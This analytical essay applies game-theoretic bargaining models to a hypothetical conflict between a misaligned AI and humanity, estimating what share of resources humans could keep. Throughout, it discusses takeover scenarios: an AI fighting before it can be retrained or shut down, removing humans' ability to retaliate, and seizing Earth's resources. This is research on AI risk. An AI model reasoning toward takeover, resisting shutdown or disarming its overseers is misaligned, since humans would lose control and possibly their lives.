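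Attempts to commit can also cause a war. In Schelling's example, two people bargain by letter, and each signs a firm offer before the other's arrives, which binds them to incompatible positions. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side can try to commit to a larger demand, with some chance of success. If the downside of trying is small enough, both sides try, and they fight if both succeed. If each has a 50% chance of success, war breaks out a quarter of the time.

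In a version of Baliga and Sjöström's model where the sides are evenly matched and each side's cost of committing is private, making war more costly makes it more likely. An uncommitted side will concede more to avoid a costlier war, so a successful commitment gains more and both sides attempt commitment more often. Measures that raise the AI's cost of fighting could therefore make war more likely. However, the model also assumes that each side would rather fight than get nothing, which in the running example stops being true of humans once p exceeds 0.85.

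Delay favors whichever side loses less while the talks continue. Humans have little reason to hurry if they still control the resources and can keep using them. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it or shut it down has to settle or fight before they do. The advantage reverses if the AI already runs the infrastructure humans depend on, or if it expects to be stronger next year. An AI that does years of human-equivalent thinking in a month may also be less patient, if it discounts future gains by its own experience of time instead of the calendar.

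Competition also affects the human share. Mohseni shows that if several AIs bid for human cooperation and only one can have it, they raise the share until it equals everything that cooperation is worth to the winner. Competition between groups of humans lowers the share, because if the AI can buy the same input from any of several groups, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Rival AIs would therefore help humans most if humans bargained together. Even then, the value of human cooperation falls to zero as AIs stop needing it, and copies of the same model might not compete at all.

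### When the AI has all the bargaining power

Mohseni also works out what humans get as the AI's bargaining power becomes complete. His p is this bargaining power (b above), not the chance of winning a war.

His result covers an AI that does not care about humans but produces more with their help. Humans need some minimum share to keep their labor, institutions and infrastructure going, and the AI prefers providing this upkeep to working alone. As its bargaining power approaches 1, the settlement approaches the AI's favorite among the divisions that humans would accept. Giving humans more than their upkeep reduces the AI's output, so it gives them only the upkeep if that is at least as good for them as disagreement. Otherwise, it has to raise their share until they are indifferent between agreeing and not agreeing. If that share is more than the AI will concede, there is no agreement. In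 every case, humans get either the payoff from their upkeep or the payoff from disagreement, whichever is better for them.

A numerical example shows how little this could be. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, a human share x is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to humans, where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything (x = 1) and s is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive (s = 10), so that humans need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before, and that human upkeep takes 2% of resources. That 2% is worth about 0.18 to humans.

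If failed bargaining would cut humans' earlier payoff by half, they would still have about 0.32 without a deal, and the AI would have to leave them about 3.8% of the resources to match that. If failure would cut their payoff by nine tenths, they would have only 0.06, and the AI could give them just the 2% upkeep. In both cases they get less than the 10% that would restore their old standard of living. Mohseni shows that humans always get less than this restoring share at the limit if the upkeep is smaller than that share and a breakdown would reduce their payoff at all.

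In the running example, a breakdown in negotiations means war, which is worth less than nothing to humans once p passes 0.85. An AI with complete bargaining power would therefore leave humans only their upkeep while it needed their help, and nothing after that. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that an AI's bargaining power grows with its capability.

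## Estimating what fighting would cost the AI

If the AI is certain to win, the highest share it will let humans keep equals its cost of fighting, c_A. The running example sets c_A at 0.05 without specifying what the AI would lose. To estimate it, someone judging a settlement would have to list the AI's possible losses and compare each with the value of the disputed resources.

### What the AI could lose

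War could destroy chips, data centers, power stations and factories that the AI would otherwise own after winning. Humans would cause some of this damage on purpose, and the AI's own attack would cause the rest. The AI could rebuild afterward, so the loss is one-off and roughly equal to the cost of rebuilding. It grows with the total value in dispute only if the war destroys a constant fraction of that value.

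An AI that relies on people to run its power supply and make its chips would also lose their labor. The research group AI Impacts argues that if everyone in a society like today's suddenly died, the AI responsible would probably doom itself too. For such a war, c_A is close to 1, and an AI with no other way to fight would let humans keep nearly everything to avoid it.

This loss disappears once the AI can replace human workers. *AGI & War* points out that most of the value in today's economy comes from people, so a conqueror who kills a population destroys most of what was worth taking. For example, the United States might easily defeat Mexico, but it would lose a trading partner and gain little. Once AI systems can do the same work as people, wages fall to the cost of running those systems, and people live on the income from their property. A conqueror could then take the land and minerals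 and replace the population with more copies of its own AI. Automation therefore reduces what the winner loses and makes the land and minerals more attractive.

Fighting takes time, and the AI loses a fraction of the prize to the delay. That fraction depends on how patient the AI is, however large the prize. If the AI values resources 5% less for each year of waiting, it loses about 5% in a war that delays it by a year, which matches the running example. A perfectly patient AI loses only what goes out of reach in the meantime, such as distant galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries away. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that AIs delayed by a month, or even a year, would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

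If an AI's assets double every year, fighting that destroys half of them sets it back by one year. For a patient AI that intends to expand far beyond Earth, that delay might reduce what it expects to own eventually by only a tiny fraction.

An AI with rivals could lose much more from a delay, as AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in a reply to Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* A couple of days makes little difference to what AIs as a whole can obtain, but a single AI that is a couple of days faster than its competitors might get a much larger share. An AI that stopped to fight humans could lose that larger share. This loss also scales with the total at stake, but it disappears if the AIs agree on how to divide that total among themselves.

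### Why a surer victory may also be a cheaper one

The calculation so far has kept c_A at 0.05 while p rose toward 1. In practice, c_A may fall as p rises. An AI might be nearly sure to win because it acts faster than humans can respond, or because it already controls the systems humans would use to resist. Either advantage would also shorten the war and limit the damage.

The simplest way to represent this is to make the cost proportional to the AI's chance of losing:

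c_A = k(1 − p).

The highest human share, 1 − p + c_A, then becomes (1 + k)(1 − p), which falls to zero as p reaches 1. Setting k to 0.5 gives the same cost as the running example at p = 0.9.

| Win probability (p) | Highest human share if c_A stays at 0.05 | Highest human share if c_A = 0.5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 0.999 | 0.051 | 0.0015 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 |

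A larger k delays the fall in the human share but doesn't prevent it. When k is 5, the highest share at p = 0.99 is 0.06, the same as with a constant cost. At p = 0.999 it is 0.006, about an eighth of what it would be with a constant cost.

There is no evidence that the relationship is exactly proportional. The human share depends more on whether the cost falls to zero or stops at some minimum. If humans could always cost the AI 0.02, however one-sided the war, the highest human share would level off at 0.02. This could happen if the AI had copies in too many places for humans to defeat it, but kept valuable equipment there that humans could wreck before they lost.

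The AI's ability to choose how it fights lowers the figure. Suppose one plan of attack wins with probability 0.99 and costs 0.05, while another wins with probability 0.97 and costs 0.01. The first is worth 0.94 to the AI and the second 0.96, so it would choose the second, which lowers the highest human share from 0.06 to 0.04. An estimate of c_A based on the most destructive war, or on the surest one, will therefore tend to be too high. The right cost to use is that of the plan with the largest p − c_A, so the AI Impacts scenario is of little use for estimating the cost to an AI that could win without killing the people it depends on.

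### A fixed loss in a growing prize

The AI's cost of fighting, as a fraction of the prize, can shrink even if the war does as much damage as before. Let K be a one-off loss, measured in resources, and let V be the value of everything in dispute. The fraction is K/V, which falls as V grows.

| Value of the prize (V) | AI's cost as a fraction of the prize (K/V) | The most humans could keep if the AI is certain to win |
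|---|---|---|
| 10K | 10% | K |
| 1,000K | 0.1% | K |
| 1,000,000K | 0.0001% | K |

The running example's 5% means that the prize is worth 20 times the damage. That might be true of a fight over part of today's economy, but 5% would be high for an AI that expects to control the solar system.

The last column does not change because an AI that would lose K by fighting will give up resources worth up to K to avoid it, whether K is a tenth of the prize or a millionth. As the prize grows, humans therefore get a smaller percentage of it but the same absolute amount. Whether K would be enough to live on depends on human needs, which the next step of the calculation covers.

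Mohseni notes that the percentage shrinks only if the damage humans can do grows more slowly than the AI's capability. Losses that scale with the prize, such as delay for an impatient AI, do not shrink as a percentage.

A very large prize also changes the relative importance of the AI's two reasons to concede anything. Suppose V is 1,000,000K and p is 0.99. The 1% chance of defeat is worth 10,000K to the AI, while the damage is worth only K. The two are equal when 1 − p equals K/V, which for this prize means a one-in-a-million chance that humans win. If the damage is fixed and the prize is enormous, a small doubt about the outcome protects humans much better than anything they could destroy. (This assumes that the AI values each extra unit of resources equally.)

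### What it would cost to leave humans alone

The bargaining model assumes that peace requires the AI to give up only the share that humans keep. In reality, the AI might also have to protect the environment humans live in and guard against what they do next. An AI with no preference about whether humans survive will spare them only if it would lose more by fighting them than by leaving them alone.

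These extra costs come out of the human share. If the AI is certain to win and c_A is 0.05, a cost of 0.01 for protecting and guarding humans lowers the most it will let them keep to 0.04. If protecting and guarding them would cost 0.06, the AI prefers war even when humans offer it everything. Fearon's proof that both sides always prefer some settlement to war does not cover this case, because it assumes that war wastes resources and peace does not.

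Soares gives several reasons why an indifferent AI would not leave humans alone. The AI could take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, so the biosphere is worth harvesting whenever it yields more energy than the harvest uses. If the AI encloses the Sun to capture its light, Earth freezes even if the AI has no interest in Earth. He also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares expects that killing humans would be easier for the AI than monitoring them everywhere or making all its infrastructure robust against a rival.

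Christiano replied in the comments on the essay that Soares should estimate the quantities involved. He guesses that killing humans would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping Earth habitable would slow its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. He expects that even a moderately advanced civilization could guard against humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources, leaving much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that they seriously inconvenience it. Another commenter adds that giving each person several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with the energy needed to keep that person alive.

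Greenblatt's estimates are similar. He thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping humans alive in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere would take less, and keeping only digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would lose little by sparing Earth but denies that this makes it likely to do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The gap would reduce the energy it collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. An AI would likewise need a reason to give up the energy.

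The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same argument in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, which is roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. But the supplement also explains that supplying sunlight would take effort, because the AI would have to keep a gap in its solar collectors that follows Earth around its orbit and aim the collectors' waste heat away from the planet. The AI would also start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans as coolant, and working around humans would slow it down.

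Much of this disagreement is about motives. Christiano thinks that tiny preferences for or against human survival would outweigh such small costs, and that AIs might well have some. Greenblatt thinks an AI that took over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, from its own preferences or from trade with others who care. His estimate of about a 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover takes this likely motivation into account. He agrees that AIs with total power and no such motivation would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth.

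An indifferent AI would have a reason to spare humans if it would lose more than these tiny amounts by fighting them. If taking Earth's sunlight meant a war that used up a billionth of its income, Yudkowsky's AI would lose less by leaving the gap. But the arguments that an AI would lose little by sparing humans usually imply that it would lose little by fighting them too. If a month's delay is negligible when the AI spends it protecting Earth, it is also negligible when the AI spends it on a war. Christiano and Greenblatt both suggest that killing people would be most useful to a weaker AI struggling to win. They put numbers on what an AI would lose by sparing humans but give no comparable number for fighting them, so their estimates do not settle which loss is larger.

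Greenblatt lists exceptions in which an AI would lose more by sparing humans, including when the AI is impatient and when several AIs are in an industrial race. In both cases, the AI would also lose more by fighting. An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year loses about 0.4% from a month spent protecting Earth and about 5% from a year of war. If it is certain to win, it will concede up to about 4.6%. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also be more open to deals, since a takeover might lose much of its value before it was complete.

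The AI may not be able to avoid a fight by ignoring people. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects to Greenblatt's scenarios of incidental death because he thinks humans would fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI that started to make Earth uninhabitable would also have to spend resources on a war, unless it had already disarmed humans.

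### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, has argued that misaligned AIs would usually lose less by compromising with humans than by fighting them. He points out that economic models of war do not require the two sides to share values or to be equally strong. People often trade with strangers whose goals differ from theirs. An AI could earn money and buy what it wanted, while a takeover might fail and expose it to punishment, especially if it needed many allies and one of them revealed the plan.

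These risks deter an AI that could lose, so the bargaining model already includes them in 1 − p or in the penalty for defeat. They shrink as victory becomes certain. Barnett allows that AIs with extreme levels of power may be an exception.

His argument about law is more promising for humans in the long run. AIs that own property and trade with each other need stable rules, and seizing human wealth would weaken those rules. AIs also become obsolete as better ones arrive, so they may not want to set a precedent for taking from the old and weak. Suppose that seizing human wealth would make AIs trust each other's property rights less and cut their output by 5%. That loss would be 5% of the prize however large the prize became, so c_A would stay at 0.05 even for AIs with no military reason to fear humans.

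This depends on AIs treating the seizure of human property as a threat to their own, but they might adopt a rule that protects only AIs. One commenter on Soares's essay compares AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still took other peoples' land. A single AI that controlled everything would have no other AIs' trust to lose. Critics also see a collective-action problem, since any one AI's theft would barely weaken the general rule and each AI would have reason to steal before the others did. Barnett answers that the law would deal with individual theft, and that AIs could expropriate humans as a group only if they decided to do it together.

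Mohseni treats institutions of this kind as a cost of conflict, so they protect humans only while that cost is large relative to what the AI can produce. If the laws still bind the AI after humans have lost their own leverage, something other than humans must be enforcing them. He argues that this enforcer would be either another AI, whose attitude to humans then matters, or a constraint within the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

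Yudkowsky replies separately to the argument from trade. Comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain by trading even if one is better at producing everything. But it compares trading with not trading and assumes that both countries continue to exist, so it does not show that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the weaker one's land. To prefer trade, an AI would have to value what humans could produce with their sunlight more than what it could produce with the same sunlight, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd.

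Even if Barnett is right that AIs would rather bargain than fight, the size of the human share still depends on c_A.

### Raising the cost by threat

Humans could try to increase c_A. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguishes the power to take or hold something by force from the power to hurt. A side that cannot stop an invasion may still be able to hurt the invader, and it can bargain by threatening to do so. In the model's terms, forces that could defeat the AI lower p, while the power to hurt raises c_A. When p is close to 1, only raising c_A can make much difference. Mohseni therefore recommends that humans preserve their ability to impose costs, because it is the only leverage they have left after an AI stops depending on them.

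Nash added threats to his bargaining theory in 1953. Each side first chooses what it will do if negotiations fail, and these choices determine the payoffs from disagreement. The two sides then divide the resources by Nash's solution. If each unit of resources is worth the same to its holder, a threat improves a side's share only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it.

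In the running example, an equal split of the surplus gives humans nothing when the AI is certain to win. Suppose carrying out a threat would add 0.20 to the AI's cost and nothing to the humans' 0.15. The AI's cost would then be 0.25, and the human share would be (0.25 − 0.15)/2, or 0.05. If carrying out the threat also added 0.20 to the humans' cost, the equal split would still leave them nothing. In both cases, the highest human share the AI would accept rises from 0.05 to 0.25. A threat of mutual destruction can therefore widen the bargaining range without improving the predicted settlement for humans.

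Nash assumed that something would force each side to carry out its threat. Without that assumption, the AI will consider whether humans still could and would carry out theirs after it attacked.

Branislav Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) studies two states that can fight and negotiate at the same time. Both know each other's strength, and fighting only harms them. Slantchev shows that they may still fight for a while before settling, because each can hurt the other and endure being hurt in return. In his model, a major reason to stop fighting, besides military victory, is that a state has become less able to hurt its enemy. Applied to a takeover, the model gives the AI a motive to attack whatever humans could use to hurt it before negotiating, because it could then offer them less.

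### Whether a threat would survive an attack

A threat adds to c_A only its expected cost to the AI, which is

damage × chance that the ability to inflict it survives an attack × chance that humans would then use it.

Suppose humans could destroy 40% of the disputed resources. If this ability has a 50% chance of surviving and humans have a 50% chance of using it if it does, the threat adds 0.10 to the AI's expected loss from fighting. If the chance of survival falls to 1%, the threat adds only 0.002. Even if humans could then destroy all the resources and were certain to use any ability that survived, the threat would add only 0.01.

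Near-certain victory usually implies that this chance is low, because an ability that could badly damage the AI could often defeat it too. Suppose that humans who successfully used the ability would win half the time. An AI with a 99% chance of winning must expect them to do so in at most 2% of wars, because otherwise humans would win more than 1% of the time. If the damage is 0.40, the threat is worth at most 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008.

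Now suppose that using the ability would win the war only 5% of the time. The AI can still be 99% sure of victory if it expects humans to use the ability in 20% of wars, and the threat can then add at most 0.08 to the AI's cost. In general, this maximum is the damage divided by the chance that using the ability would win the war, multiplied by 1 − p. This has the same form as c_A = k(1 − p), with a k of 0.8 in the first case and 8 in the second. This is one reason the AI's cost might fall along with its chance of losing.

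The limit disappears if humans could hurt the AI but never defeat it. An AI might be certain to win and still have assets it could not protect during the fighting. Their threat could also survive if it did not depend on the forces the AI would have to defeat. These cases allow a high c_A at p = 1, but they are special, and humans would have to show that theirs was one of them.

Humans may also be unwilling to destroy the AI's property once it has won, since doing so would not restore what they have lost and may harm the survivors. The AI could promise the survivors a little food and territory if they held back, and accepting might be their best choice. An AI that foresees this will discount the threat before the war starts. But humans could make retaliation automatic, or they might be angry enough to retaliate even when it hurts them.

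The AI also needs evidence that the threat is real, but that evidence may help it find and remove humans' ability to carry out the threat. Suppose the ability would cause 40% damage if used and has a 50% chance of being used if it survives. If disclosure reduced its chance of survival from 50% to 5%, the expected damage would fall from 0.10 to 0.01. Keeping the ability secret protects it, but a threat the AI does not know about cannot affect what it offers.

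A threat that remains in place during peace also makes peace less attractive to the AI. Suppose an automatic system could destroy 40% of the resources and has a 1% chance each year of going off by accident. Over 50 years the chance of an accident is about 39%, so the AI's expected loss from accepting peace is about 0.16 of the resources. If the same system adds only 0.10 to the AI's expected loss from war, it reduces the largest share the AI will concede.

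## Judging whether a share based on costs alone is worth having

An AI that is certain to win concedes at most its cost of fighting, which might be 5% of the resources, 0.1%, or one part in a billion. Whether humans should care about such a share depends on what they compare it with. Four comparisons are common: survival, living standards before AI, a fair division, and everything that humans could ever have reached.

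### Four yardsticks

Survival is the least demanding of these, but the share it requires depends on the size of the prize. Christiano's comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* equates a trillionth of human societies' resources with $100 a year, so the total is $100 trillion a year, or $12,500 for each of eight billion people. A 5% share is $625 per person a year, which would leave everyone in extreme poverty, though many would survive. A 0.1% share is $12.50, and one part in a billion is about a thousandth of a cent.

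The same fractions are worth much more if the resources being divided include those in space. Earth gets 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light by Yudkowsky's figure, so a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight Earth gets now. Because distant stars would not feed anyone, the share would have to arrive in a form people could use.

Matching living standards from before AI is a higher bar, but people can do it with fewer resources if AI makes those resources more productive. If resources become 20 times as productive, a 5% share is enough. A 0.1% share requires a thousandfold increase in productivity, and a share of one part in a billion requires a billionfold increase.

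Whether a division counts as fair depends on the baseline from which each side's gains are measured, which here is war. Mohseni compares Nash's solution with the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides the same absolute gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. In the running example, with the AI certain to win, humans can gain at most 0.20 over war by settling, and the AI at most 0.05. A human share of 0.01 gives each side 80% of its maximum gain, so humans get 1% under Kalai–Smorodinsky and nothing under the other two solutions.

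All three solutions measure each side's gains relative to what it would get in a war, so they build the AI's ability to win into the definition of fairness. If gains are measured from zero for both sides instead, all three give humans half.

Fairness could also depend on how many minds there are on each side. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds that could have superhumanly strong claims to resources. Even if each AI mind had only the same claim as a person, an equal split would give humans 5% if there were 19 AI minds per person, and 0.1% if there were 999. This assumes that the AIs have interests that count morally. Someone who thinks humans were entitled to everything they held before AI would consider both shares unfair.

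The last yardstick is the fraction of all reachable resources that humans get. If humans could otherwise have had all of them, a 5% share means losing 95%. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research supposes that a billionth of the reachable resources is one galaxy, which has about a hundred billion stars. That is vastly more than humans have now, but by this yardstick it is almost a total loss.

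| Yardstick | 5% | 0.1% | One part in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, at $625 per person a year | Enough in today's economy | Enough in an economy 50 times as large | Enough in an economy 50 million times as large |
| Living standards before AI | Restored if resources become 20 times as productive | Restored at 1,000 times | Restored at a billion times |
| Fair division, counting minds equally | Fair with 19 AI minds per person | Fair with 999 per person | Fair with about a billion per person |
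| Fraction of reachable resources | One twentieth | One thousandth | Almost nothing |

### How much humans need to be as well off as before

Mohseni uses the second yardstick because people who hope humans and AI will benefit each other usually mean that humans will end up better off than they were. He does not claim it is the right standard for judging the relationship.

In his payoff function, 1 − e^(−sx), a human share x is worth more as AI raises s, the productivity of resources in human hands. The old living standard, with x and s both at 1, is worth about 0.63. The share that restores it, x_h, satisfies

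1 − e^(−s·x_h) = 1 − e^(−1), which gives x_h = 1/s.

The exponential form is not essential here. Any payoff that depends only on productivity multiplied by the share gives the same x_h.

An AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them prefers a settlement only when x is less than γ, Mohseni's name for c_A. Its capability, κ, which is its output per unit of resources, does not affect this limit, because it scales the value of settlement and conflict equally. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is greater than x_h. A share that satisfies both conditions therefore exists only if

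x_h < γ.

The upper limit is the same as the standard model's at p = 1, but the lower limits differ. In the standard model, humans compare a settlement with war, so they will accept a share of zero when they are sure to lose. Mohseni compares a settlement with their lives before AI. An agreement can therefore be peaceful, waste nothing and satisfy both sides, but still leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

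For an AI whose cost of fighting is 0.05, three levels of productivity give these results:

| Productivity of resources (s) | Share humans need (x_h) | Shares that make humans better off and that the AI prefers to conflict | Living standard at a 5% share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | None | Half |
| 100 | 1% | Between 1% and 5% | 5 times |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Between 0.1% and 5% | 50 times |

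Unless s is at least 20, even the best available settlement leaves humans poorer than before. At s = 10, a 5% share gives them a payoff of about 0.39, down from 0.63.

Above the line, humans could do much better than before, but they won't necessarily. If the AI makes the final offer, they get nothing, however productive resources have become. The 1% share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would exactly restore the old standard at s = 100 and give them ten times as much at s = 1,000.

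Mohseni finds a similar gap between possible and actual agreements in a simulation of 16,384 combinations of parameters. In these runs humans had leverage only because the AI depended on them, not because they could damage it. A share that would leave both sides better off existed in 62.3% of cases, but the two sides agreed on one in only 36.8%. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. (These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.)

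Even when humans get more than x_h, Mohseni does not call the relationship mutualism, because this AI would produce more if there were no humans. It gives them a share only to avoid the damage they could do.

### The objection that growth makes humans cheap to satisfy

Growth might solve the problem by making x_h tiny. Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that even if AIs extorted resources from humans, humans would probably be no worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much value that people could still have "a comfortable retirement". He also thinks that as humans become less important to the economy, harming them becomes easier but less useful. Hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals today, so few people have a reason to act against them.

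Barnett was replying to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected the negotiated share to shrink to nothing. Byrnes argued that war would become less damaging and less risky for AIs over time, and that humans would have less to offer by staying alive. Eventually, he argued, the AIs would offer a painless death to humans who did not resist. Both sides might still prefer that to a war, so the bargaining model would count it as a successful settlement.

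Mohseni agrees with Barnett that, with growth, satisfying humans takes only a small share of resources, but points out that an AI that does not care about humans still has no reason to satisfy them. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, any resources it leaves to humans are a loss. Horses became easier to afford as the United States grew richer, but most of its horses and mules disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them.

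His second point is that people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much they need only so far. An AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. Yudkowsky expects such goals to be common. He argues that if training gives an AI a hundred separate preferences, at least one of them will probably always be better satisfied with a little more energy, and that is enough for the AI to want all the Sun's output.

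Growth helps more if the AI cares about humans to some degree. Mohseni calculates how much weight an AI with complete bargaining power must put on the human payoff, relative to its own output, before it will restore the old living standard. With his payoff function, the weight is κ/(κ + s/e), where e is about 2.72. If κ is 1,000 and s is only 10, the AI must give the human payoff more than 99.6% of the weight. If s has also risen to 1,000, 73% is enough. The percentages depend on the units used for the two payoffs, but the AI needs to care less about humans when their productivity keeps pace with its own.

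### Whether needs fall faster than the AI's costs

For an AI that does not care at all, everything depends on two rates. Since x_h is 1/s, humans can be better off than before only while

s × c_A > 1.

If s is 100 and c_A is 0.05, the product is 5, so humans could get up to five times the resources they need to live as they did before. Suppose each new generation of AI cuts its relative cost of fighting to a tenth, because it wins faster or has more at stake. If each generation also makes resources ten times as productive for humans, the product stays at 5. If it makes them only five times as productive, the product halves each time and drops below 1 in the third generation. By then humans need 0.008% of the resources, but the AI will concede no more than 0.005%.

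Mohseni's point about land and energy matters most when the AI is getting more out of a fixed stock of resources. His model keeps the total at 1, so if people need a minimum amount of land and energy, x_h cannot fall below that amount. But c_A can keep falling, as long as the damage humans could do does not grow along with the AI's output.

The argument is weaker when growth comes from expansion. If humans need a fixed amount N of resources, x_h is N/V, just as c_A is K/V for a fixed loss K in a prize V. The condition x_h < c_A then reduces to

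N < K.

The comparison no longer depends on the size of the prize. Suppose the prize is 20K and humans need 0.2K. They need 1%, and the AI will concede up to 5%. If the AI then expands into a thousand times as many resources, humans need 0.001% and the AI will concede up to 0.005%, so they can still get five times what they need. People's fixed need for land and energy therefore does not defeat the objection from growth in this case. But growth does not help if the AI would concede too little to begin with. If humans needed 2K, they could get at most half of what they needed, both before and after the expansion.

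In an expanding economy, the objection would fail if K fell as the AI learned to protect its property. Christiano's estimate that an advanced civilization could guard against humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources suggests that K could become very small. If the AI would lose a trillionth of its resources in a war, and keeping Earth habitable took a billionth, humans would need a thousand times more than the AI would concede. Greenblatt's least demanding option, keeping people only as digital copies, would take about a trillionth, which is right at the limit. These are rough guesses, and Christiano's figure is for guarding against humans, not fighting them, but they show that a share can be a tiny fraction of the AI's resources and still be more than it would lose in a war.

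Mohseni accepts one exception. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from humans, humans keep their old living standard even without an agreement. He thinks this is unlikely for an AI with open-ended goals, which could leave people worse off by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

### Why people can value the same settlement so differently

Suppose humans are offered 0.1% of all reachable resources, enough to give everyone alive a long and comfortable life. Someone who cares mainly about survival and comfort might consider this almost as good as having everything. Someone who cares about how much of the universe eventually contains flourishing lives, and who sees no value in what the AI would do with its part, would consider it a thousandth as valuable as having everything.

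Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a view close to the first when he judges superintelligence by the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. By that standard, a small share that brought much longer lives would be a very good result. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, focuses on the difference between a future in which humans merely survive and a great one. He groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction as futures of roughly zero value. On his view, a 5% share would save something important, but one part in a billion would hardly differ from losing everything.

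One of Mohseni's robustness checks can represent people who care about both their living standard and their share of resources. He adds a part to the human payoff that rises only with the share, however productive resources become. If this part gets half the weight and the old living standard still counts as 0.63, the other part can contribute at most 0.50, even with unlimited productivity. Humans then need about 26% of the resources to reach 0.63. An AI whose cost of fighting is 0.05 would never concede that much.

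People may also value the ability to correct the AI. Mohseni considers a human payoff that combines consumption with control. Suppose that before AI, humans had full control and their consumption was worth 0.63 out of a possible 1. If control has more than about 27% of the weight, no amount of consumption can then make up for losing all control. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that it takes little to satisfy people who care only about consumption, but he doesn't think this is true of people who also want to be able to correct the AI.

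These differences affect which offers humans would accept, as well as how they feel about them. In the running example, humans facing an AI with a 99% chance of winning would accept any share, because a war would cost them more than their 1% chance of victory is worth. That cost, c_H, is measured as a fraction of the prize, and people who care about scale may consider even the deaths of everyone alive small compared with the whole reachable universe. If they put c_H near zero, they would value a war at about 1% of the prize and reject an offer of 0.5% that people concerned with survival would accept.

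## Adjusting for an AI that values extra resources less and less

The calculation so far assumes that the AI values its last unit of resources as much as its first. With a 99% chance of winning and nothing to lose from the fighting itself, such an AI would accept no less than 99% of the resources. But an AI might value extra resources less and less, just as someone who mainly wants a long and comfortable life gains little from a second galaxy. It would then settle for less than 99%, because war would put at risk the first units, which provide most of what it wants.

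Economists represent such preferences with a utility function, u(w), which gives the value the AI places on holding a fraction w of the resources. With diminishing returns, u rises more and more slowly as w grows. The AI chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of u over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let u(0) be 0, and let c be the AI's cost of fighting, now measured in utility instead of resources.

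### How the curve changes the largest human share

If the AI fights, it gets u(1) with probability p and nothing otherwise, and it loses c either way. If it settles, it gets u(1 − h). It therefore accepts when

u(1 − h) ≥ p·u(1) − c.

When p is close to 1 and c is small, h is usually small as well. Over such a short stretch the curve is almost a straight line, with slope u′(1), the value to the AI of one more unit when it already has nearly everything. Giving up h then reduces its utility by about h·u′(1), so u(1 − h) is roughly u(1) − h·u′(1). Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

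h ≤ [(1 − p)·u(1) + c] / u′(1).

For an AI that values resources linearly, u(1) and u′(1) are both 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier limit, 1 − p + c_A. With diminishing returns, u′(1) is smaller than u(1), so the AI concedes more for each percentage point of risk, by a factor of u(1)/u′(1).

Suppose u is the square root of w. The ratio is then 2, so the human share should roughly double. With p at 0.99 and no costs, the AI accepts when √(1 − h) is at least 0.99, which means 1 − h is at least 0.9801. Humans keep up to 1.99% instead of 1%. At p = 0.999 they keep 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and at certainty they still get nothing. Making u more sharply curved only changes the multiple. If u is the tenth root of w, the ratio is 10, and humans keep 9.6% at p = 0.99 but only 0.1% at p = 0.9999.

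The human share is much larger if the AI's utility levels off long before it has everything. With u(w) = 1 − e^(−100w), for example, 5% of the resources gives the AI more than 99% of the possible utility. Here u′(1) is so close to zero that the approximation, which requires a small h, gives a human share far above 1. The exact condition is therefore needed, and at p = 0.99 it gives the AI 4.6% of the resources and humans 95.4%.

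An AI could also have a goal it can fully satisfy. If it wants 1% of the resources and has no use for more, humans can keep 99% even when it is sure to win. It would be indifferent between this settlement and a war if fighting did it no harm, and would prefer the settlement if fighting harmed it even slightly.

| Win probability (p) | Linear | Square root | 1 − e^(−100w) | Fully satisfied by 1% |
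|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 19% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.0% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
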